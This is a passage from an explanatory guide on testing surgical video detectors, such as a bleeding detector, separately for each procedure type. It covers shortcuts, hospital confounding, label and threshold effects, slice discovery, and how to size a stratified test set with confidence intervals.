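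A detector can depend heavily on how the tools and setting in its training video look. In *Real-Time Tool Detection in Laparoscopic Datasets for Surgical Training in Low-Resource Settings*, Choudhry, Ali and colleagues (2025) filmed 24 urologists moving pegs with two graspers in a box trainer, a plastic box that stands in for the abdomen. Their most accurate detector reached an mAP of 99.5% at an IoU of 0.5, although the test frames all came from one video. The models trained on the box-trainer video could not generalise "at all" to video of real patients.

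The size of that drop is uncertain. The paper's text mentions falls of about 20% to 50% on a stricter mAP, but its table of results on patient video covers only detectors the team had retrained on such video.

In a second box trainer, the exercise was again peg transfer, but the instruments had coloured tips, and the background and camera angles differed. The mAP of 22 detectors fell by 22 to 52 points. Neither box contained blood, smoke or living tissue, so much of the failure on patients may have come from the unfamiliar look of the scene rather than the difficulty of live surgery.

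Choudhry and colleagues also found a case where changing the procedure did little harm. They retrained the detectors on 508 images from hysterectomies and tested them on about 340 images from colorectal surgery. The change in mAP ranged from −6 to +6 points. These detectors only had to draw a box around any instrument, a skill that may carry over between operations much better than naming the instrument.

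An evaluator can check whether unfamiliar instruments are the cause by counting misses for each instrument model. If the detector finds graspers equally often in lung and gallbladder surgery but misses the staplers that appear only in the lung videos, the unfamiliar stapler is the likely cause. If it also misses graspers more often in the lung videos, the tissue or the camera may be part of the cause.

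### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it detects a target from something that usually appears with the target. The shortcut works while the two appear together and fails in an operation where they don't. Reinke and colleagues list particular endoscopes, surgical teams and room layouts among the accidental cues in surgical data. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) found that, in video from room cameras, models meant to identify staff focused on street shoes under the gowns or on distinctive eyewear.

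Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation*, directly tested whether models depend on an organ's surroundings. They trained models to outline organs in images of open surgery on pigs, then erased one organ at a time from the test images and measured how well a model outlined the organs that remained. The largest drop was in the gallbladder's score when they erased the liver, even though the gallbladder itself had not changed. On average, the liver makes up 83.9% of the gallbladder's border with other tissue.

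Models that processed the whole image were the most accurate on ordinary scenes, with a Dice score of 0.83 on colour images. Their scores fell by 10% to 46% across six kinds of altered, covered or partly hidden scene. Models that classified each pixel separately, without using its surroundings, did no worse when organs were isolated or removed, though they were the least accurate on ordinary scenes.

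Context can help a model. Surgeons use it too, and de Jong and colleagues deliberately built it into their model. When they removed the component that tracks the stage of the operation, the model's Dice score dropped from 0.70 to 0.67. But context can also raise the average score while making the model less reliable in operations with unusual surroundings.

A model can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on gallbladder removal and used heat maps to estimate which parts of each image influenced the answer. One surgical model had an F1 score of 0.74 for recognising the hook, an instrument for cutting and sealing tissue. When it recognised the hook correctly, only 6.6% of the most influential area lay on the hook. A thin instrument fills little of the frame, so this share would be low for many models. Still,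 more of the influential area lay on the instruments for general-purpose models than for surgical models, even though the general-purpose models were generally worse at naming the instruments.

Cheng and colleagues then blacked out the areas that most influenced another surgical model. The model's five best guesses no longer included the correct instrument, action and tissue in 28.2% of the frames where they previously had. Covering an irrelevant part of the scene removed the correct answer in one example, while in another the correct answer remained even though the patch covered the instrument.

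Those two examples suggest how to check for a shortcut. The evaluator covers the target and leaves its surroundings visible, then does the reverse. A detector that still reports a covered target is using a shortcut. A black patch can disturb a model wherever it lies, so the evaluator also tests a patch of the same size on an unrelated part of the image as a control. To test whether the shortcut helps explain the gap, the evaluator can hide the usual surroundings in gallbladder video and see whether the detection rate falls towards the rate in lung surgery.

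### Procedure type mixed up with hospital or camera

If all the lung video comes from one hospital and all the gallbladder video from another, a gap in the detector's performance between the two procedures may be partly or entirely due to differences between the hospitals. *RobustSurg* (2025) lists factors that can differ between hospitals, including instruments, camera manufacturer, colour, aspect ratio, camera orientation, lighting and the surgeons' expertise.

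A model's accuracy can drop sharply at a different hospital, even when the operation is the same. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained separate models in London, Milan and Beijing to recognise the phases of robotic prostate removal, in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*. On new recordings from their own cities, the Milan model labelled 87% of frames correctly and the Beijing model 89%. On nine London recordings, the Milan model scored 72% and the Beijing model 63%. The London model scored 93% on the same nine recordings, so they were not unusually hard.

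The spread of 20 to 30 points arose within a single procedure type. Liu and colleagues caution that surgical technique, training data and the image-processing part of the model all differed, so they cannot say how much each contributed. *CPKD* (2025) presents a model that recognises phases in operations that remove growths from the lining of the digestive tract through a flexible endoscope. The model did worse on 95 videos from two outside centres. *CPKD* attributes this to differences in tools and levels of experience, but also does not separate their effects.

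The check is a table of results by procedure and hospital. Suppose the invented bleeding detector produced these detection rates:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 95% | 45% |
| Lung resection | No video | 40% |

Without the 45% for gallbladder removal at hospital B, the 55-point gap looks like a problem with lung surgery. The full top row shows that the detector loses 50 points on gallbladder removal when it moves to hospital B, where it does only 5 points worse on lung surgery. If hospital B had no gallbladder video either, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the surgery, and someone would have to collect more video. The same table can be made with camera models in place of hospitals.

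Some types of surgery use their own kind of camera, such as the thin endoscope in pituitary surgery. In those cases, separating the effect of the camera from that of the surgery would help explain the gap but would not change the detection rate a hospital should expect.

### Labels that differ between procedures

The detector may perform the same in both procedures while the labels differ. Suppose the people who labelled the gallbladder videos marked only bleeds that needed treatment, while those who labelled the lung videos marked every ooze. The detector finds 20 of the 50 labelled bleeds in the lung videos. If only 21 of the 50 needed treatment, and those include all 20 that the detector found, its detection rate under the gallbladder definition is 95% and the gap disappears.

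Inconsistent labels can also create a real gap. If annotators label an ooze as a bleed in one procedure and as background in another, the model trains on contradictory labels for similar images.

Published studies often give too little detail to rule this out. King and colleagues found that 47 of the 122 studies did not report how many people labelled the data. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 conference papers and found that 98% did not report how much the labellers disagreed.

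Sites can still differ under a shared protocol. Liu and colleagues used one set of phase definitions in all three cities, but some phases, such as removal of the pelvic lymph nodes, never occurred in London. The Milan and Beijing models could still output the labels for those phases, and every such output on a London recording counted as an error.

Researchers can check the labels by having one group of people relabel a sample from both procedures under the same written definition, without seeing the original labels or the detector's output. If rescoring the detector against the new labels closes most of the gap, the old labels caused most of it.

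### One threshold for every procedure

A detector can separate bleeds from background in lung surgery and still miss most of them because its confidence values are lower there. A threshold that suits gallbladder removal then rejects many correct detections. Confidence can be lower when targets are smaller, blurrier or less like the training examples. The out-of-body classifier from Lavanchy and colleagues showed this pattern at new hospitals, where its detection rate fell but its AUROC barely changed.

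The evaluator can test this with stored confidence values and no retraining. The key is to compare the procedures at the same false alarm rate instead of the same threshold:

| Procedure type | Threshold | Bleeds found | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 0.60 | 760 of 800 (95%) | 0.5 |
| Lung resection | 0.60 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0.1 |
| Lung resection | 0.35 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 0.5 |

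In this invented case, the threshold accounts for 48 of the 55 points. If finding 44 lung bleeds had instead produced 20 false alarms an hour, the detector would be failing to distinguish bleeds from background, which changing the threshold could not fix.

Reinke and colleagues list missing information on calibration among the common flaws in surgical AI studies. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A detector can be well calibrated on the pooled data but badly calibrated on one type of procedure, so calibration also needs to be reported separately for each type.

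### A learned order of steps

Many surgical models use earlier video as well as the current frame. If the training operations nearly always follow one sequence, the model can learn the sequence along with the appearance of each step. This mainly affects phase recognition, but a detector of bleeding or instruments can have the same weakness if it uses earlier video. Its confidence that a clip applier is present might stay low until it has processed a long dissection.

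Some systems are deliberately designed to expect surgical phases in a certain order. *TTDF* (2026) describes a filter that improves the detection of phase changes, partly by discarding detected changes that are "workflow-illegal". This removes false alarms when an operation follows the expected order, but it could also discard a correct detection when a surgeon works in a different order.

Standard training data may contribute to the problem. King and colleagues note that the operations in Cholec80 mostly follow a linear course. An earlier model had reached an average precision of 91% for phase recognition on Cholec80. In a later competition on HeiChole, another set of gallbladder removals, the best team reached an F1 score of 65%. *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (2021) suggests that HeiChole's lack of a rigid phase order may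 be one reason for the lower score. The two scores use different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

The models in the prostate study combine the last 20 seconds of video with a compressed memory of everything before. In 27 of the 35 Beijing operations, surgeons began dissecting the tip of the prostate before they cut through the front of the bladder neck. None of the 39 London operations followed that order. On the London recordings, the Beijing model mislabeled 73% of the frames showing the bladder neck cut as an earlier phase, the freeing of the bladder. The model could have made this error because it had learned the Beijing order, and the step that usually came first there had not yet happened. Differences in appearance could also have caused the error, and Liu and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

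A direct test is to clear the model's memory before each short clip and compare the results with those from continuous video. If detection in the unfamiliar procedure improves, the earlier video was causing errors. The evaluator can also rearrange segments of a familiar operation. A large drop in performance would suggest that the model relies on a learned order, although the abrupt cuts between segments can also cause errors. Cutting and rejoining the video without changing the order shows how much of the drop comes from the cuts.

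### Cases that are harder for anyone

Some bleeds are hard to see on video. Blood may collect behind the lung, or smoke may hide the source until the bleeding has stopped. A low detection rate in such cases reflects the limits of the video as much as those of the detector.

Comparing the detector with people on the same video helps to separate the two. Suppose surgeons who watch each recording once, at normal speed, find 97% of the bleeds in gallbladder removal. Their result in lung resection could lead to very different conclusions:

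| Procedure type | Detector | Surgeons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Lung resection, if the bleeds are easy to see | 40% | 92% | 52 points |
| Lung resection, if the bleeds are hard to see | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

In the second row, the video shows what the detector needs, but the detector misses it. In the third, people miss nearly as much as the detector does. We can't tell which row applies to lung resection from the surgeons' 97% in gallbladder removal, so surgeons and the detector have to be compared on lung resection itself. Pooled human results, like pooled detector results, can hide differences between types of surgery. For instance, De Jong and colleagues compare their model with a second annotator on test video from all nine procedure types together. The difference of 0.15 in Dice score could be similar in all nine or come mostly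 from two or three.

Such comparisons are rare. Reinke and colleagues found that 80% of the papers they examined gave no human baseline, clinical threshold or other context for their results.

The comparison also needs a reference more complete than one viewing can provide. A separate panel could establish which bleeds occurred by replaying the video slowly, watching what happened next and reading the operation notes. The surgeons in the comparison should watch the same video as the detector, without rewinding. If the same people set the reference and took the test, their score would be too high.

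The detector misses 60% of lung bleeds, so a hospital should not rely on it to find them, even if people do no better. But if people miss as many, the bleeding may not be visible in the picture, in which case a better camera position is more likely to help than more training video.

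## Choosing which subgroups to test separately

Before testing, an evaluator has to decide which kinds of operation to score separately. The evaluator should start with the intended use, the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device does, on whom and in which procedures. Every procedure type named in the statement should get its own result, but broad terms have to be broken down into specific procedures first. "Laparoscopic surgery" covers gallbladder removal, bowel resection, hernia repair, hysterectomy, kidney removal and many other operations. "Minimally invasive surgery" also covers lung resection, which is not strictly laparoscopic because the camera enters the chest.

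A manufacturer that groups two procedure types should state why. A good reason is that the operations are similar in ways that affect whether detection fails, such as their tissue, instruments, cameras and steps. It isn't enough that both are bowel operations, since the grasping model in *Attachment Anchors* did worst on one type of bowel operation. Similar detection rates in a small pilot aren't enough either, because chance can hide a large difference.

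### How finely to divide procedures

Procedures can be divided at several levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Specialty | Chest surgery |
| Operation | Lung resection |
| Variant | Lobectomy, or wedge resection (removal of a small piece of lung) |
| Step | Dividing a branch of the pulmonary artery |

The type of operation is usually the best default subgroup, because hospitals schedule by operation and can switch a detector on or off for each one. Finer subgroups are worth reporting where the anatomy, the instruments or the danger of a missed detection varies within one type of operation.

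A standard catalogue keeps the categories consistent between hospitals. SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms, arranges procedures from general to specific, and a procedure can sit under several broader terms. Laparoscopic gallbladder removal, for example, is both a kind of gallbladder removal and a kind of laparoscopic operation. An evaluator who stores the most specific code for each video can add up the results by organ or by approach without relabelling anything. If a video is labelled only "chest surgery", the evaluator has to go back to the records to place it in a narrower group. Many hospitals use national billing codes instead, which someone has to map to the catalogue. Steps need their own labels with start and end times, because a code for the whole operation doesn't show when each step happened.

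Categories that are too coarse hide gaps, just as a pooled score does. Suppose that 30 of the 50 lung bleeds in the running example happened in lobectomies and 20 in wedge resections, and that the detector found 5 of the lobectomy bleeds (17%) and 15 of the wedge resection bleeds (75%). The 40% for lung resection as a whole is well above the rate for lobectomies and well below the rate for wedge resections.

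Categories that are too fine contain too few events to measure detection reliably. Dividing the 30 lobectomy bleeds equally among the five lobes would leave six per lobe, and detecting one more bleed would then raise a lobe's detection rate by 17 percentage points. The next section covers how many events a subgroup needs. Subgroups too small to report alone can be merged under the nearest broader term, as long as the report lists them.

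### Other properties to combine with procedure type

Two videos of the same operation can still differ in ways that affect detection. Six properties are worth recording for every operation:

| Property | Groups to compare | Why detection may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Open, laparoscopic, robotic | The view and the instruments change |
| Camera | Manufacturer and model | Colour, sharpness and distortion change |
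| Hospital | Each hospital, marked as new or present in training | Equipment and technique vary |
| Surgeon experience | Trainee, fully trained | Pace and camera handling vary |
| Urgency | Planned, emergency | Inflamed or injured tissue looks different |
| Blood in view | None, some, a lot | Old blood can hide new blood or look like it |

Testing every combination of these properties is rarely possible. Even with two groups per property, there are 64 combinations within each procedure type, more than the number of lung bleeds in the example. Testing one property at a time is more practical and gives 12 results per procedure type instead of 64. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for medical images because the number of cases per combination shrinks so quickly. This approach can miss a problem confined to one combination, such as emergency robotic surgery,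 so testers can also include a few specific combinations that surgeons consider risky.

Sometimes nobody recorded the property that defines a subgroup. CAPRA, a method from Li and colleagues, predicts the property from the image and then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of cases where the property is known. They tested it on eye, skin and chest images. A similar tool might tag surgical video for smoke or blood, but hospital records are a better source for the surgeon's experience or the urgency of the operation.

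A study of surgeons shows why one comparison at one hospital isn't enough. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) examined SAIS, a system trained only on video from the University of Southern California (USC) to rate stitching in robotic prostate removal as high or low skill. They compared how often its low-skill ratings were right for experts, who had done more than 100 robotic operations, and for novices.

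| Skill and hospital | Low ratings that were right, novices | Low ratings that were right, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 71% | 75% |
| Needle driving, USC | 85% | 75% |
| Needle driving, Houston Methodist | 57% | 80% |

Taken alone, the USC results for needle driving suggest that SAIS was unfair to experts, but the Houston results for the same skill suggest the opposite. Prostate size had a more consistent effect. In needle handling, low ratings were less reliable for operations on smaller prostates at all three hospitals in the study, by 4 to 15 points.

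The reversal at Houston is uncertain because only five surgeons contributed video there. The measure also depends on what share of each group's clips really show low skill, so part of each difference may come from the mix of clips. Kiyasseh and colleagues had too few samples to test combinations such as expert female surgeons, and they warn that a bias can appear in a combination even when it is absent from each group alone.

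Models can do better than expected on a subgroup that looks difficult, such as video with blood in view. Tomar and colleagues built a separate bloody test set for gauze detection, and eight of their ten models had a higher Dice score on it than on the generic set. The best model scored 0.85 on the bloody set and 0.82 on the generic one. There was good reason to expect low scores, because earlier detectors had struggled with blood-soaked gauze. The team's explanation is that blood was common in the training video, so the models had learned what soaked gauze looks like.

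Other measures were less favourable. The best model's IoU was 0.75 on both sets, and its outlines followed the edge of the gauze less closely in the bloody set. The comparison is also rough, because each set came from only four patients, so gauze size or camera position could account for a difference of 0.03, and the generic set included some blood-saturated gauze. Tagging every frame for the amount of blood would have allowed a cleaner comparison within the same patients. Detectors trained on clean video may well do worse in blood, but the result is still a good reason to measure a subgroup even when the outcome seems obvious.

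### Subgroups that no label records

Someone had to think of each of the subgroups so far. Hidden stratification is the presence of subgroups that the labels do not record and on which a model may do much worse. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of x-rays. They tried three ways to find such subsets.

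One method is to complete the label scheme, which means experts list the subgroups they consider important and label the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone, a less common location. This is the most systematic method, and only the test set needs the extra labels, but it takes a lot of expert time and misses any subgroup the experts forgot to list.

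Auditing errors by eye means looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a chest x-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set for drains. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, closer to the higher figure because about 80% of the cases had a drain. The model was therefore worst on the patients who most needed it, since those with a drain were already being treated and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. An audit like this takes less work than full labelling, but it depends on a person noticing the pattern, which is hard when the subgroup is rare.

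Surgeons often bring in a suction tube when they notice blood. If most bleeds in the training video have a suction tube in view, a bleeding detector may learn to respond to the tube and miss bleeds that nobody has noticed yet. An evaluator can check this by tagging each bleed by whether a suction tube was in view.

The third method is clustering. An algorithm groups the cases by how the model represents them internally, and the evaluator compares a group with many errors to one with few. This worked well on the collapsed lung cases, where 17% of the high-error group had a drain, against 84% of the low-error group. It failed on a set of bone and joint x-rays, where the two groups contained nearly equal shares of the subgroups that the radiologist had already found to matter. A person still has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

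### Automated slice discovery

Later methods develop this kind of clustering under the name slice discovery, a slice being a set of cases that share some property. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced one of the best-known methods. The full process has four steps, of which Domino automates the first three:

1. Embed the cases. A pretrained model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. Domino uses models trained on images paired with text, which also give an image and a matching description similar numbers.
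2. Cluster them by appearance and error. The aim is to find groups of cases that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way.
3. Describe each cluster. Domino compares the cluster's average with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one. A person can also look at the images and write a description.
4. Confirm the description on new data. The evaluator gathers new cases that match the description, including those the model gets right, and measures performance on all of them.

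In the second step, Domino scores how well a case belongs to a cluster by multiplying several terms:

**score = cluster's share of cases × fit of appearance × (fit of true label × fit of prediction)^γ**

The user has to choose γ, which sets the balance between clusters with uniform errors (high γ) and clusters with a uniform appearance (low γ).

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a slice with poor performance. It identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but missed nearly two-thirds. The researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. Finding no bad slice is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

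A slice that the method finds can also mislead. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then tested each description on a sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual.

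| Images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Slices from Domino | 73% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot, another method | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Descriptions that matched most of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct than other descriptions. The three people who saw the same slice all agreed on its meaning only 25% of the time.

The likely reason is that these methods look for errors, so they can group together failures from a type of case that the model mostly handles well. The example detector missed 40 bleeds in gallbladder removal. Suppose that 15 of them form a cluster, which a surgeon describes as "bleeding while fluid rinses the area". In new video, the detector finds 57 of the 60 bleeds that match this description, or 95%, the same as its overall rate in gallbladder removal. The description fitted all 15 misses but did not identify a weak subgroup.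 Without the fourth step, the developer might have spent months collecting video of rinsing.

Newer studies have tested other versions of slice discovery on chest x-rays and adapted the idea to object detectors. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest x-rays. They used a simplified version of Domino to form 15 groups on one set of images, then measured performance on another. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded properties such as sex, age and x-ray view.

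The contrast arises partly because the method used the model's own predictions to form the groups. A group of images with high predicted scores will have high sensitivity and many false alarms. In one group, sensitivity was 98%, but the model correctly cleared only 2% of healthy cases. AUROC varied less than sensitivity, ranging from 0.67 to 0.89 across these groups, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 across the recorded groups. Some of the groups also had no clear explanation. Two with similar recorded properties differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and a different embedding model produced groups with different characteristics.

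*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) clustered chest x-rays using radiology reports and recorded properties as well as the images. The added information raised the share of the ten top-ranked cases that belonged to the affected subgroup from 62% to 74% when the planted weakness was on a rare x-ray view, but lowered it from 67% to 51% when the weakness came from wrong labels. Operation notes might similarly help in surgery, but inconsistent bleed labels could make the method fail.

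In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped images by their balance of fine and coarse detail. In one test, one of these groups had an AUROC of 0.645, while groups based on age, sex and view all scored between 0.82 and 0.87. They picked that group because it scored worst and measured it on the same images, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The method is still worth trying on surgical video, where blur and smoke remove fine detail.

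A further difficulty with surgical detectors is that one frame can contain several correct detections and one miss. *VISLIX* (2025) therefore clusters individual detections, each with some of its surroundings, instead of whole images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits each cause. It keeps a proposed cause if errors are more common for objects that fit it better.

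On everyday photographs, 73% of GH-ESD's ten top cases belonged to the true slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. It did better on misses (79%) than on false alarms (64%). It also produced a list that a person could read, with 102 slices, 74% of them relevant. The earlier method produced 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of them relevant. But the benchmark was cleaner than real data, because its creators replaced the models' predictions outside the known slices with correct answers. GH-ESD also cannot reliably find a failure that is rare in the test data, so it cannot make up for a test set with hardly any lung surgery.

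None of these studies used surgical video, where frames from one operation look so alike that a cluster may contain only one patient. It is safer to use one clip per bleed and ignore any cluster that doesn't include several patients, preferably from more than one hospital.

### A worked list for the bleeding detector

Suppose the manufacturer says that the running detector "alerts the surgical team to new bleeding during minimally invasive abdominal and lung surgery". The test set contains gallbladder removals, colorectal resections and lung resections. A reasonable list would be:

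| Subgroup | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | Own result, with planned and emergency surgery separate | An inflamed gallbladder looks different and bleeds more easily |
| Colorectal resection | Own result, with the right colon separate | Its anatomy and appearance differ from the rest of the bowel |
| Lung resection | Own result, with lobectomy and wedge resection separate | The combined 40% hides rates of 17% and 75% |
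| Gastric bypass, hernia repair, hysterectomy and other abdominal operations | Own result for each, or a stated reason for grouping | The intended use covers them, but the test set has none |
| Robotic and non-robotic surgery | Results within each procedure type | The instruments and camera control differ |
| Hospital and camera | Results within each procedure type | Either could be mistaken for an effect of the procedure |
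| Surgeon experience | Results within each procedure type | Trainees and experts may move the camera differently |
| Blood already in view: none, some or a lot | Results within each procedure type | Old blood may hide a new bleed or trigger a false alarm |
| Suction in view when the bleed starts: yes or no | Results within each procedure type | The detector may have learned to respond to the suction tube |
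| Slow ooze, steady flow or spurting | Results within each procedure type | Spurting bleeds may be rare but are the most urgent |
| Clusters from slice discovery | Results on new video only | Many descriptions turn out to be wrong |

Open surgery is not on the list because the intended use excludes it. If a surgeon switches to open surgery partway through, the evaluator scores only the video from before the switch. Given the fourth row, the manufacturer can either collect more video or name fewer operations in the intended use.

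The evaluator should finalize the list of subgroups before running the detector on the test set, and mark any added afterwards as exploratory, because with enough subgroups, one will look bad by chance. The people who tag the video for blood, suction and type of bleed should not see the detector's output, since knowing that the detector missed a bleed could influence how they tag it.

For some rows, such as oozes and spurts, the evaluator can report only a detection rate, because a false alarm has no bleed to classify. Procedure type, hospital, surgeon and blood in view also apply to video without a new bleed, so the evaluator can report false alarms per hour for these too, provided that someone tags that video.

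## Building, sizing and reading a stratified test set

A stratified test set has enough cases from each subgroup to report a separate result for each. The test set for the bleeding detector in the running example had 800 bleeds from gallbladder removal and only 50 from lung resection, and nobody chose those numbers in advance. An evaluator who builds a new set should fix the definitions and the rules for including videos before running the detector, because it is too easy to adjust a definition or drop a difficult video after seeing the results.

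### Defining the event and the acceptance floor

The evaluator starts by writing down what counts as a bleed, because published studies disagree. Magara, Sivarasu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based automated bleeding monitoring in conventional and robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery*, reviewed 21 studies and could not combine their results statistically. Some studies defined bleeding by frame, others by pixel or by event, and they reported different measures. F1 scores for detection ranged from 34% to 90%, and a reader can't tell how much of that range comes from the detectors and how much from the definitions. One model had 85% accuracy but a 31% detection rate, which can happen when most of the test video shows no bleeding.

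A usable definition might be "new blood flowing from tissue for at least three seconds, starting when it becomes visible". The start is tied to visibility because surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas, and the gas pressure can hide a small bleed. Magara and colleagues note that such a bleed can become serious after the pressure drops. The test recordings should therefore run to the end of the operation and include the surgeon's final check.

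The definition also needs a time limit for alerts. Reinke and colleagues tested whether models could identify when an event happened in clips of up to five minutes, counting an answer as correct if it was within five seconds of the true time. The best model scored 43%, while GPT-5.5, given the question but no video, scored 21%. On complete operations, the best score was 28% and GPT-5.5 without video scored zero. Short clips make lucky matches more likely, so it is better to test on whole operations and to record each alert's delay as well as whether it met the limit.

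The next step is to set the acceptance floor, the lowest detection rate at which a hospital may use the detector on a procedure type. In the running example, suppose the lower end of the confidence interval must reach a floor of 85% for every procedure type, and the detector may raise no more than one false alarm per hour. Reinke and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what performance is sufficient and which failures rule out use regardless of the average score.

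### Splitting by patient

Frames from one operation look so alike that a detector can do well on test frames if it has trained on other frames from the same patient. When Reinke and colleagues randomly divided frames between training and testing, a network that outlines instruments had a Dice score of 0.74 on the test frames but only 0.55 on unseen video. All video from one patient therefore has to go into the same split.

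Many studies do not follow this rule. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, by Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, reviewed 188 studies of models that recognise instruments, anatomy or bleeding in minimally invasive abdominal surgery. About 58% of the studies split their data by patient, and 30% split it by frame.

A patient can also end up in both the training and test sets when developers combine public data sets. Of the 121 studies that used public data, 68 used Cholec80 or a set derived from it, and another popular collection, m2cai16, partly overlaps with Cholec80. A team that trains on one and tests on the other may be testing on patients from its training set. Developers of general-purpose models often don't disclose their training data, so unpublished recordings are the safest test material for those models.

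If there is enough video, the evaluator can hold out whole hospitals as well as patients. The result then also reflects the differences in equipment and technique to expect at a new customer's hospital.

### How precise a result from 50 bleeds is

The detector found 20 of 50 lung bleeds, or 40%, but a different 50 bleeds would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the test many times on new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the detector's true detection rate.

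For a detection rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With rate p, n events and z = 1.96, its limits are

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

For 20 of 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For a detector that found 60 of 60 bleeds, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%.

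Both formulas assume that the bleeds are independent. In practice, a smeared lens or unusual anatomy can make a detector miss several bleeds in the same patient. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the results within an operation are no more alike than results from different operations, and 1 if the detector finds either all or none of the bleeds in each operation. With m bleeds per operation, the loss of information is

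**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Suppose the 50 lung bleeds came from 10 operations with 5 bleeds each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 50 bleeds carry as much information as 50 / 1.8 ≈ 28 independent ones. Using 28 instead of 50 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 24% to 58%. The detector still fails on lung resection, because even the upper end is well below the 85% floor.

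Treating frames as independent makes the interval far too narrow. If each lung bleed lasted 60 frames and the detector flagged every frame of the bleeds it found, it would flag 1,200 of the 3,000 bleeding frames. The formula would then give an interval of 38% to 42%, although the data still came from ten patients.

A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for the correlation without needing a value for ρ. The method draws operations at random, with repeats allowed, then draws events from within each chosen operation and calculates the score. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Reinke and colleagues compared this method with a bootstrap that treated every frame as independent. The hierarchical intervals were 2.3 times as wide for the Dice score on instrument outlines in ten operations, and 13.3 times as wide for mAP on recognising surgical actions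 in 45 gallbladder removals. Part of that larger difference may arise because the hierarchical version also averaged the scores by video.

Either method is rough with only ten operations, because ten patients give a poor estimate of how much patients vary. Yet most published results have no confidence interval. Only 2% of the studies that Carstens and colleagues reviewed reported one, and only one of the 46 conference papers that Reinke and colleagues examined did.

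### How many bleeds to collect

Suppose the developer improves the detector and expects it to find 95% of lung bleeds. If it finds 57 of 60 independent bleeds, the Wilson interval is 86% to 98%, with the lower limit just above the 85% floor. If it finds only 56, the lower limit is 84% and the detector fails.

With 5 bleeds per operation and the same correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 60 × 1.8 = 108 bleeds for the same precision. The number of operations depends on how many bleeds each one supplies:

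| Bleeds per operation | Design effect | Bleeds needed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 72 | 36 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 108 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 168 | 17 |

Labelling more bleeds per operation reduces the number of recordings needed, but the benefit shrinks quickly. At a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator would need at least 12 operations, however many bleeds were labelled in each. That correlation is a guess until there are pilot results. If it were 0.5, the evaluator would need 180 bleeds at 5 per operation.

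Even 60 independent bleeds are too few for a reliable test. A detector with a true rate of 95% finds the required 57 of 60 or more only about 65% of the time, so a good detector would fail about one test in three. With 100 independent bleeds, it has to find at least 92 to clear the floor, which it does about 94% of the time. At a design effect of 1.8, getting the equivalent of 100 independent bleeds means collecting 180 bleeds from 36 operations.

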